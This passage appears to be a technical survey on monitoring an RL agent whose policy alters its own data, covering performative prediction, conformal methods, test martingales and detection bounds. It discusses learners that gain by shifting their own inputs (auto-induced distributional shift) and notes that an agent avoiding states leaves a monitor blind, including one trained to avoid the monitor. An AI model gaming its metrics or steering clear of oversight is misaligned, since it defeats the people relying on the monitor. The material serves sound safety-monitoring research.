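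The third row contains a zero only because the first monitor records so little. If it also logged the robot's exact position, it would record more positions off the centre line once the floor was oily. An alarm from it could then have either cause. If the transition monitor raised no alarm over many trips through both corridors, that would be good evidence that only the policy had changed.

### Thin data and hidden variables

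A real monitor has to learn the transition probabilities from its log. If the log holds 1,000 trips under the reference policy, only about 50 went south, and the new policy will make about 600 such trips in the next 1,000. A model trained on those 50 may predict the south corridor badly, so its dynamics residuals can rise although the building is the same. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning use the product of ratios above to compare a learned model with the real environment, and Wibowo and colleagues note that a gap in the transition terms may then reflect an error in the model rather than a change in the world. An ensemble of networks helps somewhat to distinguish the two, because large residuals suggest a lack of data where the networks disagree and a change in the world where they agree.

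More data would not solve the problem if the monitor leaves out something that matters. Let $x$ be the part of the state that the monitor logs and $h$ the part that it does not. The transition probabilities in the log are then averages over $h$:

$$P_\pi(x' \mid x, a) = \sum_h P_\pi(h \mid x, a)\; T(x' \mid x, h, a).$$

The first factor on the right depends on the policy. Suppose the robot skids in the south corridor on 2% of trips with a light parcel and 20% with a heavy one, and the monitor does not log weight. The reference policy sends only light parcels south, while the new one sends equal numbers of light and heavy parcels. The skid rate there rises from 2% to 11%, and even a monitor with unlimited data would wrongly report that the floor had become slippery. Logging weight would prevent this false report.

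Missing information can also conceal a real change. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left with probability 0.7 and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera image is mirrored. The agent still observes "left" 70% of the time, so its first observation gives no sign of either change. Once the agent moves, its movement appears mirrored, which can reveal the camera fault.

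### Agents that change their world for good

Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, describe a robot that does one task a day by walking, for a reward of 8, or running, for a reward of 10. Running wears out its motors and slightly reduces later rewards for both walking and running. If each day of running cut all later rewards by 5%, a robot that always ran would earn less per day from the sixth day on than the 8 earned by a robot that always walked. But on any single day, running would still earn 25% more than walking. A learning method that attributes the decline to outside causes will therefore choose to run every day and make the damage worse.

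The log makes this mistake more likely. If the robot mostly ran during data collection, the logged rewards for walking also fall over time, even though walking does no harm. Chandak and colleagues' method first estimates the reward a policy would have received in each past episode, and then how that reward would have changed if the robot had been following the policy all along. This requires the rule by which performance changes to stay fixed, even though performance itself does not.

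Whether the worn motor is an environment shift depends on what counts as the state. If the state includes the amount of wear, $T$ never changes, and the robot has moved into states with worn motors. If the state excludes wear, $T$ has changed, because the same command in the same state now has a different result. Both descriptions are mathematically sound, but the first has limited use with standard methods for a single endless episode. Chandak and colleagues point out that these methods assume the agent can always return to earlier states, and a robot can't return to unworn motors.

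Lasting effects also undermine the test of reinstalling the old policy to see whether the alarms stop. The alarms might continue because the motors are still worn, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the new policy wasn't responsible. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) models this kind of delay by making each round's transition probabilities depend on both the current policy and the previous round's probabilities.

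### Learners that gain by changing their inputs

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in an algorithm's input distribution caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. A crash predictor trained in summer will encounter snowy roads in winter regardless of its behaviour, so that shift is not auto-induced. A collision alarm that helps drivers avoid crashes causes a desirable auto-induced shift.

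Krueger and colleagues are mainly concerned with systems whose designers did not intend them to cause shifts. A news recommender rewarded for predicting clicks can improve its predictions, or it can change its audience so that clicks become easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would raise measured performance, *revealed* if the training method would teach that behaviour more often than chance given enough capacity and experience, and *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way. An incentive can be present for years without effect until a change in the training method reveals it, even if the measure of performance stays the same.

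Their first experiment is a prediction task with two random targets that both average zero, so the best current prediction for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second target, the first target has no variance at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes all of the first target's variance later. Ordinary gradient descent does not learn to do this, because it adjusts each prediction to reduce only the current error.

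The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, many learners now made the distorted prediction. A learner that has already incurred the extra error from that prediction and now has easier targets performs well when the procedure compares learners, so the procedure copies it.

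The second experiment is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives the agent 0.5 more reward at the current step but 1 less at the next. Agents trained to maximize only the current reward should therefore have learned to defect. They did under the basic algorithm, but under population-based training they often cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent copying.

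An agent can fail this test even if it gives no weight to future rewards. Krueger and colleagues also ran Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, with no such weight and no population. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time. It could not observe its previous action, but a policy that changes slowly tends to repeat its actions. Many of its defections therefore followed defections and earned −0.5, while many of its cooperative moves followed cooperation and earned 0. As with the unlogged parcels, a hidden part of the state varied with the policy and distorted the averages. Krueger and colleagues had fixed the starting state and given the agent one artificial memory of a poor reward for defecting. Without these conditions, it always learned to defect.

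In the third experiment, a simulated recommender offered ten types of article to ten types of user. Recommending an article increased that user type's interest in similar ones, and users who liked their recommendations came back more often. Twenty trials used population-based training and 20 did not. Accuracy rose faster with population-based training, users' interests drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically shrunk to a single type of user. The extra drift appeared only among learners with more than 60% accuracy. Less accurate learners caused less drift with population-based training than without it.

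This simulation has the drift built in, so it cannot establish how much drift real recommenders cause. It does show that changing the training procedure can increase the drift even when the performance measure stays the same. The same selection could act on a novelty score if the score counted towards performance.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment so that the benefit of one learner's action goes to the next. In the two simple tasks, this cut the unwanted behaviour to near the level of the basic algorithms. However, with ten learners and copying at every step, agents in the dilemma still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work for the recommender. The copies of the audience became different from one another, and the best behaviour in one was no longer the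 best in another.

### People who respond to the agent

If the robot starts to use the south corridor more, forklift drivers may move to the north one. The policy has then changed the transition probabilities through other people's decisions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, gives similar cases from hospitals. An ageing population changes the mix of patients regardless of the hospital's software, whereas a system that predicts which patients need urgent care may itself change who arrives.

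Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide the standard mathematics for such feedback. A prediction is *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If a model with parameters $\theta$ produces data from the distribution $\mathcal D(\theta)$, and $\ell$ measures its error, its *performative risk* is

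$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb E_{Z \sim \mathcal D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

An *optimal* model has the lowest performative risk, where each model's error is measured on the data that it would produce. A *stable* model has a lower error than any other model on the data that it produces, so retraining on those data would return the same model.

A biased coin shows the difference. A visible feature $X$ is either 1 or −1. The forecast probability of heads is $\tfrac12 + \theta X$, and the true probability is $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$, where $\mu$ is the coin's own bias and $\varepsilon$ is the forecast's influence on the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues show that $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ for the stable model and $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$ for the optimal one.

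Let $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ both be 0.2, and take a coin with $X = 1$. If the first forecast is 50%, the true chance is 70%. Retraining gives a forecast of 70%, which raises the true chance to 74%, and further rounds converge on 75%. At this stable point, the forecast equals the true chance, and the average squared error is 0.1875. The optimal forecast is 83%, although the true chance is then only 77%. Its error is lower, at 0.1833, because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable. Krueger and colleagues found the same kind of incentive in their simulated recommender.

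Accuracy is a weak standard when forecasts affect outcomes. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence the data, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable.

Retraining does not always converge. If the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half, and 1 otherwise, the retrained forecast alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the error function is smooth and curved enough and the data respond only weakly to changes in the model. Under related conditions, stable and optimal models lie close together, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that in general a stable model can be far from optimal.

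This matters when engineers replace a monitor's reference data at every retraining. In the alternating example, the monitor could raise an alarm after every round even though no outside event has occurred. At a stable point, it would raise no alarms because the new data resemble the old, but the model could still be influencing the data, and its influence could be bad.

### Policies that reshape their own environment

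In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) extended the idea to agents. Both the rewards and the transition probabilities depend on the policy in use, so $T$ becomes $T_\pi$ and one change of policy can alter both sums in the log ratio. Their simplest example has one state and two actions. If the agent chooses action $a$ with probability $\theta$, the reward is $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon\theta$ for $a$ and $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon\theta$ for $b$. Always choosing $b$ is stable and gives an average reward of $\tfrac12$ per step. Choosing $a$ with probability $\tfrac14$ raises the average to $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon/8$, because it increases the reward for $b$. But retraining in that environment would lead the agent to choose $b$ every time, and the average would fall back to $\tfrac12$.

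The researchers also simulated a grid in which a main agent steers towards a goal while other agents can overrule its moves but are penalized for doing so. Each time the researchers retrained the main agent, the others adjusted to its new policy. Retraining converged when the others adjusted smoothly, but not when a small difference in expected value could reverse their choices. A stronger *regularizer*, here a penalty that discourages the main agent from concentrating on a few states and actions, helped retraining converge.

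Later work has relaxed some of these limits. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) extends retraining to problems whose transitions and rewards have a linear structure. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives the first method that provably reaches an optimal policy, rather than just a stable one, in polynomial time. The proof requires that the environment respond smoothly to changes in the policy, that the regularizer outweigh that response, and that every policy visit every state with some minimum frequency. The warehouse does not meet the last requirement, because a robot that starts at the dock and always goes north never reaches the south corridor.

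Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, considers agents that draw a policy at random from a mixture at the start of each episode. A mixture is *globally stable* if no single alternative policy would do better on average in the environments the mixture produces. *Local* stability weights each possible improvement by how often the policies in use, rather than the alternative, reach the state where it applies. A learning method can achieve local stability no matter how abruptly the environment responds. Global stability is harder to achieve, and Mandal constructs a case in which every mixture falls short of it by at least a fixed amount. An agent can therefore look stable in the data it collects even though a better policy exists that would pass through states the agent seldom visits.

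### Separating the causes by experiment

*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) proposes running several monitors at once and treating the first alarm as a clue to which component needs attention. The clue can mislead when two things change together. If the new policy and the oil in the warehouse appeared at the same time, the monitor of corridors would raise an alarm after about six trips and the monitor of transitions after about 30. Engineers who acted on the first alarm would inspect the software and might not look at the floor. Wibowo and colleagues say that finding an unknown source from observed data is an open problem.

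Deliberately varying a model's output gives stronger evidence of whether the model caused a shift. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, point out that ordinary drift detectors cannot tell whether a model caused the drift. Their method, CheckerBoard, temporarily replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern that assigns one label to some regions of the data and another label to the rest. After a set period it swaps the labels. If cases in a region become more common when they receive one label and less common when they receive the other, the predictions are affecting the data, because drift from other causes should not follow the swaps.

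In simulations, the method falsely reported such an effect in 0% to 20% of runs without one. Longer periods between swaps made real effects easier to detect. Detection became less reliable when the deployed model handled a larger share of the cases, because fewer cases then followed the pattern.

The warehouse engineers could similarly assign the robot's corridor at random for alternating blocks of trips. If forklift traffic in the north corridor rose and fell with the assignments, the robot would be one of its causes. Permanent damage, such as a worn motor, would not reverse between blocks, so the engineers would need to compare several robots assigned to different corridors.

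## Alarm thresholds when the agent selects the data

Suppose the warehouse engineers will accept a needless alarm on at most 5% of trips. *Conformal prediction*, the usual way to set a threshold that meets such a limit, ranks each new score among old ones. It requires almost no assumptions about how the scores are distributed, but the old and new trips must be interchangeable. They no longer are once the robot has changed its route.

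### Ranking a new trip among old ones

Let a trip's score be its largest dynamics residual. After they have trained the model that predicts transitions, the engineers record $n$ further trips with scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$. A new trip with score $s$ then has the *conformal p-value*

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i : s_i\ge s\}}{n+1},$$

and the alarm sounds when $p$ is at most 5%. With 100 old trips, this happens when no more than four of them scored as high as the new one.

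The 101 trips are *exchangeable* if every ordering of them is equally probable. The new trip is then equally likely to have any rank, so its chance of ranking in the top five is 5/101, just under 5%. Any score would have this false-alarm rate, even one made of random numbers, which would detect nothing. The engineers rank whole trips rather than single steps because neighbouring steps resemble each other and are not exchangeable.

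The 5% false-alarm rate is also an average over all the logs the engineers might have recorded. If their 100 trips were unusually smooth, the threshold will be too low for as long as they use it. About nine logs in ten would give a long-run false-alarm rate between 2% and 9%.

### What a new policy changes

As before, the reference policy takes the south corridor on 5% of trips and the new policy takes it on 60%. Suppose the south corridor has an uneven floor, so 40% of trips there score above the threshold, compared with 3% in the north. The change of route then raises the false-alarm rate from 4.9% to 25%.

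A subtler problem arises if the engineers chose the new policy because the few south trips in their log were fast. If one of those trips had come after the log ended, the robot might still be going north. The new trip therefore depends on the trips the engineers compare it with.

Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this *feedback covariate shift*. Independent observations from one distribution determine a new distribution of inputs, and the next input comes from that new distribution. Each input still leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities as before. In the warehouse, the input is the corridor and the outcome is the trip's score. Oil on the floor would violate the last condition by changing the probabilities of the scores in a corridor, so a monitor built on these assumptions can raise an alarm.

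### Weighting the old trips

A simpler correction would be enough if the engineers had chosen the policy without looking at the log. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced it. Each old trip $x$ gets a weight $w(x)$, which is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If the building has not changed, the transition probabilities cancel and only the two policies' action probabilities remain. A south trip has a weight of 0.60/0.05 = 12, and a north trip has a weight of 0.40/0.95 ≈ 0.42. The p-value of a new trip $x$ becomes

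$$p=\frac{w(x)+\sum_{i:\,s_i\ge s} w(x_i)}{w(x)+\sum_{i} w(x_i)}.$$

Suppose the log contains 95 trips through the north corridor and 5 through the south. A new trip goes through the south corridor, and four old trips, two in each corridor, scored at least as high as the new one.

| Trips | Number | Weight of each | Total weight | Weight of those scoring at least as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, north | 95 | 0.42 | 40 | 0.84 |
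| Old, south | 5 | 12 | 60 | 24 |
| New, south | 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| All | 101 | | 112 | 36.84 |

Without weights, the p-value is 5/101, or about 5%, and the alarm sounds. Weighting raises the p-value to 36.84/112, or 33%, so there is no alarm. The lack of an alarm seems right, since two of the five old south trips scored at least as high.

To account for the dependence as well, Fannjiang and colleagues swap each old observation in turn with the new one, work out which input distribution the altered data would have produced, and use that distribution to calculate the old observation's weight. A fast trip south that had led the policy to favor going south would usually get a smaller weight, because the robot would have been less likely to go there without it. The method requires that the order of the data not affect the new distribution.

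In general, this means training a new model for every old observation and every possible outcome of the new one, though some simple models have a shortcut. Engineers with plenty of data can instead choose the policy using half the log and set the threshold using the other half. The policy then does not depend on the calibration trips, so the ordinary weights are valid.

Fannjiang and colleagues tested their method on protein design, in which a laboratory measures some proteins, trains a model on them and uses the model to choose which to make next. They used a data set with the measured brightness of all 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein. For each designed protein, the method gives a range of plausible brightness, made up of all the values that would not set off an alarm. The ranges were meant to contain the measured value 90% of the time, and they never did so more than 92.4% of the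 time, so they were barely wider than necessary. Using the ordinary weights, which ignore that the choice of new proteins depends on the earlier measurements, often gave wider ranges.

### When the weights become useless

In the warehouse table, the new trip's own weight is 12 out of 112, so its p-value cannot be lower than 10.7%, however strange the trip was. With a limit of 5%, no trip through the south corridor, which the robot now uses most, can set off the alarm. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, but only because the monitor cannot raise an alarm there. The engineers would need about 228 logged trips before even the strangest south trip could trigger an alarm, compared with 19 without weights.

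Five old trips carry most of the weight. A common formula for the *effective sample size*, $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$, gives about 14 for this log of 100. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) points out that this reduction makes the achieved error rate more variable.

If the old policy never entered the side aisle, calculating the weight of a trip there would require dividing by zero. To rule this out, *KMM-CP* (2026) requires the new distribution to give zero probability to anything that had zero probability under the old one. If the old probability is tiny but not zero, the weight can still be very large. For example, if the old policy used the aisle once in 10,000 trips and the new one uses it on half its trips, each trip there has a weight of 5,000. Long trips can also have very large weights. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of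 20 successive actions, the weight of the whole trip is $2^{20}$, about a million.

The same thing happened when Fannjiang and colleagues designed proteins for the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. They had more than eight million measured sequences and could control how strongly the design procedure favoured high predictions. At the strongest setting, more than 17% of the designed proteins got an infinite range, compared with almost none at the milder settings. An infinite range is correct but gives no information about the protein. However, many of them together are a useful sign that the procedure has moved too far from its data.

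### Many rounds of choosing

If a robot retrains every week, this week's trips depend on last week's policy, which depended on earlier trips. In *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) prove that weighting the observations can make the ranking valid for any joint distribution that has a probability density. The correct weight for an observation is the probability that it arrived last, given all the observed values but not their order.

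Suppose a robot makes two trips, and we know only that one went north and the other south. The first trip was equally likely to go either way. After a north trip, the robot goes south with probability 0.1, and after a south trip, it goes north with probability 0.5. The order "north, south" has probability 0.05, and "south, north" has probability 0.25. The chance that the south trip came last is therefore 0.05/0.30, or one in six. If the trips were exchangeable, it would be one in two.

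This calculation covers every possible order of the observations, and even 20 observations have more than two quintillion orders. It also requires the joint probability of the data, which is usually unknown. That is much less of a problem when an agent selects the data, because the agent's designers know how likely it was to make each choice, and the unknown probabilities of the outcomes cancel if the environment has not changed. But with 32 initial observations and ten rounds, the exact calculation still has about $5\times10^{15}$ terms. Keeping only the terms from the last three rounds reduces this to about 69,000, but the exact guarantee is lost.

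In tests of protein design with a neural network, the researchers kept three or four rounds of terms in the approximation, and the ranges contained the true value at the target rate throughout ten rounds. Unweighted ranges and the one-round correction both fell below the target rate. The approximation also worked for 70 rounds of active learning, in which a model requests the measurements it is most uncertain about. But some ranges in the protein tests were again infinitely wide, and the researchers could reliably prevent this only by limiting how far the agent shifted its choices. They describe a general conflict between control, which involves change, and statistics, which requires consistency.

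### Choosing the policy that tested best

All these corrections are for assessing a policy that has already been chosen. Engineers often want to use the test results to choose the policy, which introduces another error.

Suppose engineers have 20 candidate policies, and each damages a parcel on 10% of trips. They test each policy on 100 independent trips. Each policy's estimated damage rate is correct on average, but the lowest of the 20 estimates averages about 4.8%. If the engineers accept any policy with five or fewer damaged parcels, each policy has a 6% chance of passing, but there is a 69% chance that at least one of the 20 passes. Decision theorists call this the *optimizer's curse*. Choosing the policy with the fewest novelty alarms would mislead the engineers in the same way.

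Another 100 trips with the winning policy would give an unbiased estimate, but they would let a policy of unknown risk control a real robot, which the engineers were trying to avoid.

### Capping the change in policy

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, make the choice of policy part of the calibration. They start with a policy $\pi_0$ that is known to be safe and a policy $\pi_t$ that somebody has optimized for performance. A cap $\beta$ then defines a policy between them:

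$$\pi_t^{(\beta)}(a\mid x)\ \propto\ \min\big(\pi_t(a\mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\big).$$

The symbol $\propto$ means the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the robot damages 1% of parcels in the north corridor and 20% in the south.

| Cap $\beta$ | Trips north | Trips south | Parcels damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 95% | 5% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 89% | 11% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% | 4.8% |
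| 4 | 67% | 33% | 7.3% |
| 12 | 40% | 60% | 12.4% |

The top row shows the safe policy and the bottom row shows the optimized one. If the engineers will accept 5% damage, the highest cap they can allow is about 2.

The robot can follow the capped policy by *rejection sampling*. It draws an action from the optimized policy, accepts it with probability $\min(1, \beta\pi_0/\pi_t)$, and draws again if it rejects the action. With a cap of 2, it accepts every proposal to go north and one in six proposals to go south. Out of 100 proposals, it accepts about 40 trips north and 10 trips south, which gives the 80% and 20% in the table. Rejection sampling avoids the rescaling step, which an agent that writes long texts or designs proteins could not compute because it would have to add up the probabilities of every possible output.

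To choose the cap, the method estimates the risk of each capped policy from the safe policy's log, using likelihood-ratio weights. It starts with the smallest cap, stops when the estimate exceeds the tolerated risk, and chooses the last cap that passed. Because it stops at the first failure, it cannot choose a larger cap that looks safe only by luck.

The estimate also includes an allowance for the next trip, which equals the worst possible loss times the largest share of the weight that the trip could have. In the warehouse, a south trip has a weight of 0.20/0.05 = 4 when the cap is 2. With 100 logged trips, the allowance is 4/104, or 3.8 percentage points, which raises the estimated damage to about 8.5%, so a cap of 2 fails. With 10,000 trips, the allowance is almost zero and the same cap passes. A short log therefore keeps the robot close to its old behaviour.

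If $\alpha$ is the tolerated risk and losses lie between 0 and $B$, the expected loss $L_t$ of the capped policy satisfies

$$\mathbb E[L_t]\ \le\ \alpha+\max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits the average relative change in the chosen cap when one observation replaces another. If $\alpha$ is 5%, $B$ is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 2%, the guarantee is 6.9% rather than 5%. The theorem also uses exact weights, while the practical algorithm treats all earlier policies as a single mixture and estimates the largest weight from samples.

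The guarantee requires the engineers to already have a policy whose risk is within the limit. They must know how probable each action is under each policy, and no policy may rule out an action that another allows. The environment and the mix of situations must stay the same. The guarantee is an average over situations and logs, so the robot could still act recklessly in a rare situation. The cap also limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the safe policy, but the engineers set it by stating a tolerated risk rather than by guessing how much divergence is safe.

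Prinster and colleagues report three main experiments, one of which tests the cautious search without a cap on a policy. GPT-3.5-Turbo had answered about 4,850 medical questions, and a filter removed claims in which the model had low confidence. A stricter filter can increase the share of false claims if it removes true ones, so earlier conformal methods that assume a stricter filter is always safer do not apply directly. For limits from 0.5% to 10%, the cautious search kept the share of false claims at or below the limit and retained at least as many true claims as two alternatives.

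Researchers tested the cap in active learning on data about robot arms, aircraft wings and medical spending. A model began with 48 records and made ten further requests, favouring records it was uncertain about. The researchers had added an artificial rule that made unusual records more likely to be forbidden. With a tolerance of 20%, the cap kept forbidden requests at the target level while the model's predictions improved, and in some cases the predictions became more accurate than without the cap.

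In the last experiment, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in a simulated version of protein design. Without a cap, the share of invalid sequences soon rose above 80%. The cap controlled this share, and with tolerances above 60% the search found slightly better sequences than it did with no cap, probably because it wasted fewer tests. Such a high tolerance makes sense when a failure only wastes a test, but not for a robot working near people. The experiment does not show that a strict limit can be imposed without making the search less effective.

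### Betting that something has changed

Conformal policy control assumes a stable environment, so someone still has to watch for changes. Engineers may check a warehouse robot's monitor after every trip for months. If each trip has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 trips is over 99%.

A *test martingale* limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. It is the wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets that something has changed, at odds that are fair if nothing has. Suppose the gambler starts with 1 unit and bets that the skid rate on north trips has risen from 2% to 30%, as it did after the oil spill. A skid multiplies the gambler's wealth by 0.30/0.02 = 15, and a north trip without a skid multiplies it by 0.70/0.98 ≈ 0.71. On a dry floor, the average multiplier is exactly 1. The gambler can never go into debt and places no bet on south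 trips.

By *Ville's inequality*, wealth of this kind has at most a $1/c$ chance of ever reaching $c$ times its starting value. An alarm set at 100 times the starting value therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever sounding falsely.

This bound holds even though the robot selects the data, because each bet on a north trip is fair regardless of why the robot went north. The robot may choose its corridor based on all its earlier trips, or even on the gambler's current wealth, and the engineers may look and stop at any time. The monitor needs no weights, but it needs the true skid rate. If a dry floor actually causes skids on 4% of trips, the average multiplier is 1.29 and the bound no longer holds.

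A *conformal test martingale* avoids this requirement by betting on p-values. If the trips are exchangeable and ties are broken at random, the p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. A simple bet on low p-values multiplies the wealth by $1.5-p$, so a p-value of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 by 0.6. The multiplier again averages 1. But a robot that changes its route breaks exchangeability, so the wealth may grow even when the building hasn't changed.

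*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) monitors deployed prediction models by betting on weighted p-values. It runs two martingales. The first uses only the inputs. When it detects a shift, a classifier begins to estimate the likelihood ratio between new and old inputs, which supplies the weights. The second martingale uses the weighted p-values. If only the second rises, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. If both rise, the inputs have probably shifted too far for the weights to correct. An inaccurate estimate of the ratio can also cause an alarm.

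In one test, Prinster and colleagues shifted the inputs of a model of medical spending without making its prediction ranges less reliable. The unweighted martingale raised an alarm and the weighted one did not. They then changed the relation between inputs and outcomes in three data sets. With a 1% limit on false alarms for both methods, the weighted martingale detected these changes after an average of 116, 190 and 173 records, while an earlier method that tracked prediction errors took 537, 603 and 803. The unweighted martingale was about as fast as the weighted one, so the weights removed needless alarms without noticeably delaying detection.

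It is less clear how well this would work for a robot that keeps learning. The first four versions of the paper contained an incorrect theorem about when weighted p-values are independent. The corrected theorem allows each observation to depend on which values came before it, but not on their order. A robot that updates its policy after every trip will often violate this condition, because the same trips in another order would have produced a different policy. The condition holds if the inputs shift once and then follow a fixed distribution, which is the case the system is designed for. The models in the experiments also made predictions without choosing their own inputs, and the paper leaves agents to future work.

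### Missed changes

Conformal p-values and test martingales limit only false alarms, so a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies every such limit. Whether a monitor detects a real change depends on its score, its bets and where the robot goes.

Suppose oil raises the skid rate in the north corridor from 2% to 5%. The gambler who bet on 30% will usually lose almost everything, because skids are too rare to make up for the losses between them. This gambler has a less than 10% chance of ever reaching 100 units, no matter how long the robot runs. A gambler who bet on 5% would typically reach 100 units after about 280 north trips. If the robot always goes south, neither gambler places a bet.

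## Changes the agent never encounters

A monitor that relies only on the robot's own trajectory cannot detect oil in a corridor the robot never enters, no matter how much data the monitor has or how good its novelty score is.

Suppose two worlds differ only in how they respond to actions that the agent never takes. The transition probabilities for those actions don't affect the probability of any trajectory the agent can produce, so every trajectory is equally probable in both worlds. The monitor's only input is the trajectory, apart perhaps from random numbers of its own, so a given trajectory leads to the same chance of an alarm in either world. The alarm is therefore equally probable in both worlds.

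Suppose the north floor is dry in one world and oily in the other. If the monitor raises an alarm on 5% of days in the dry world, it also does so on 5% of days in the oily one, and it misses the oil on the other 95%. The false-alarm and miss probabilities add up to 1, as they would for a monitor that raised alarms at random.

The policy may involve chance or depend on everything the robot has seen so far, as long as the policy follows the same rule in both worlds. It also doesn't matter why the robot avoids the north corridor. The corridor may be slow, a manager may have closed it, or the robot may have been trained to avoid the monitor.

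### How much evidence a visit provides

Most policies visit most places occasionally, so the practical question is how many visits a monitor needs. Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, prove a formula that helps to answer it. Let $T_0$ be the old transition probabilities and $T_1$ the new ones, and let $N(s,a)$ be the number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ during some period. If the agent follows the same policy in both worlds, the divergence between the trajectories is

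$$D(P_0\,\|\,P_1)=\sum_{s,a}\mathbb E_0[N(s,a)]\;D\big(T_0(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,T_1(\cdot\mid s,a)\big).$$

The formula multiplies the expected number of visits to each state-action pair by the divergence of the transitions there, then sums over all pairs. It follows from the log ratio of a trajectory's two probabilities. The policy terms cancel, leaving one transition term per step, and each visit to a pair contributes that pair's divergence on average. A pair the agent never visits contributes nothing, even if its transitions have changed completely.

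The *Bretagnolle–Huber inequality* converts this divergence into a limit on any monitor. *Efficiently Solving Discounted MDPs with Predictions on Transition Matrices* (2025) states it alongside the divergence formula. For an alarm, it becomes

$$P_0(\text{alarm})+P_1(\text{no alarm})\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,e^{-D(P_0\|P_1)}.$$

The left side is the false-alarm probability plus the miss probability.

Suppose the robot sometimes has to cross a conveyor belt by a narrow ramp. It used to succeed on 90% of attempts, but the ramp has worn down and it now succeeds on 50%. The divergence per visit is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)\approx 0.368$ nats. The lower bound on the sum of the two error probabilities is about 0.35 with one expected visit and about 0.0003 with 20.

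With no visits the inequality gives only 0.5, although the true sum is 1. The exact answer comes from *Le Cam's lemma*, as stated in *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025). The smallest possible sum of the two errors is 1 minus the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between any one event's probabilities in the two worlds. *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV* (Canonne, 2022) discusses a sharper bound on that distance, $\sqrt{1-e^{-D}}$, which gives the correct sum of 1 when there are no visits. The table compares both bounds with the best a monitor could achieve on the ramp after exactly that many attempts.

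| Visits | Bretagnolle–Huber bound | Sharper bound | Best achievable sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.03 |

These are lower bounds, and a real monitor can do much worse. After 20 attempts, the best rule is to raise the alarm if six or more have failed. This rule gives a false alarm about 1% of the time and misses the worn ramp about 2% of the time.

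The average number of visits can also be misleading. Suppose the robot has a 5% chance of getting a job that involves 20 crossings and otherwise never uses the ramp. The expected number of visits is one, but 95% of the time the robot collects no evidence about the ramp, so the two error probabilities sum to at least 0.95.

A monitor needs at least 4.4 expected visits to the ramp to get both error rates down to 5%. A robot that crosses the ramp once in 1,000 trips would have to make at least 4,400 trips. If the building had 1,000 such ramps and any one of them might have worn down, the monitor would need separate visits to each. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues construct their hardest learning problems in a similar way. The agent walks down a branching tree, and only one action, taken at one end point and at one moment, improves its chance of reaching the reward.

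Visits before the change provide no evidence of it. *Bandit Quickest Changepoint Detection* (Gopalan, Lakshminarayanan and Saligrama, 2021) proves a version of the formula that counts only what the agent does from the change onward. If a ramp broke yesterday, a log of 10,000 earlier successful crossings gives the monitor a good estimate of the old success rate but no evidence of the break.

### Evidence from elsewhere

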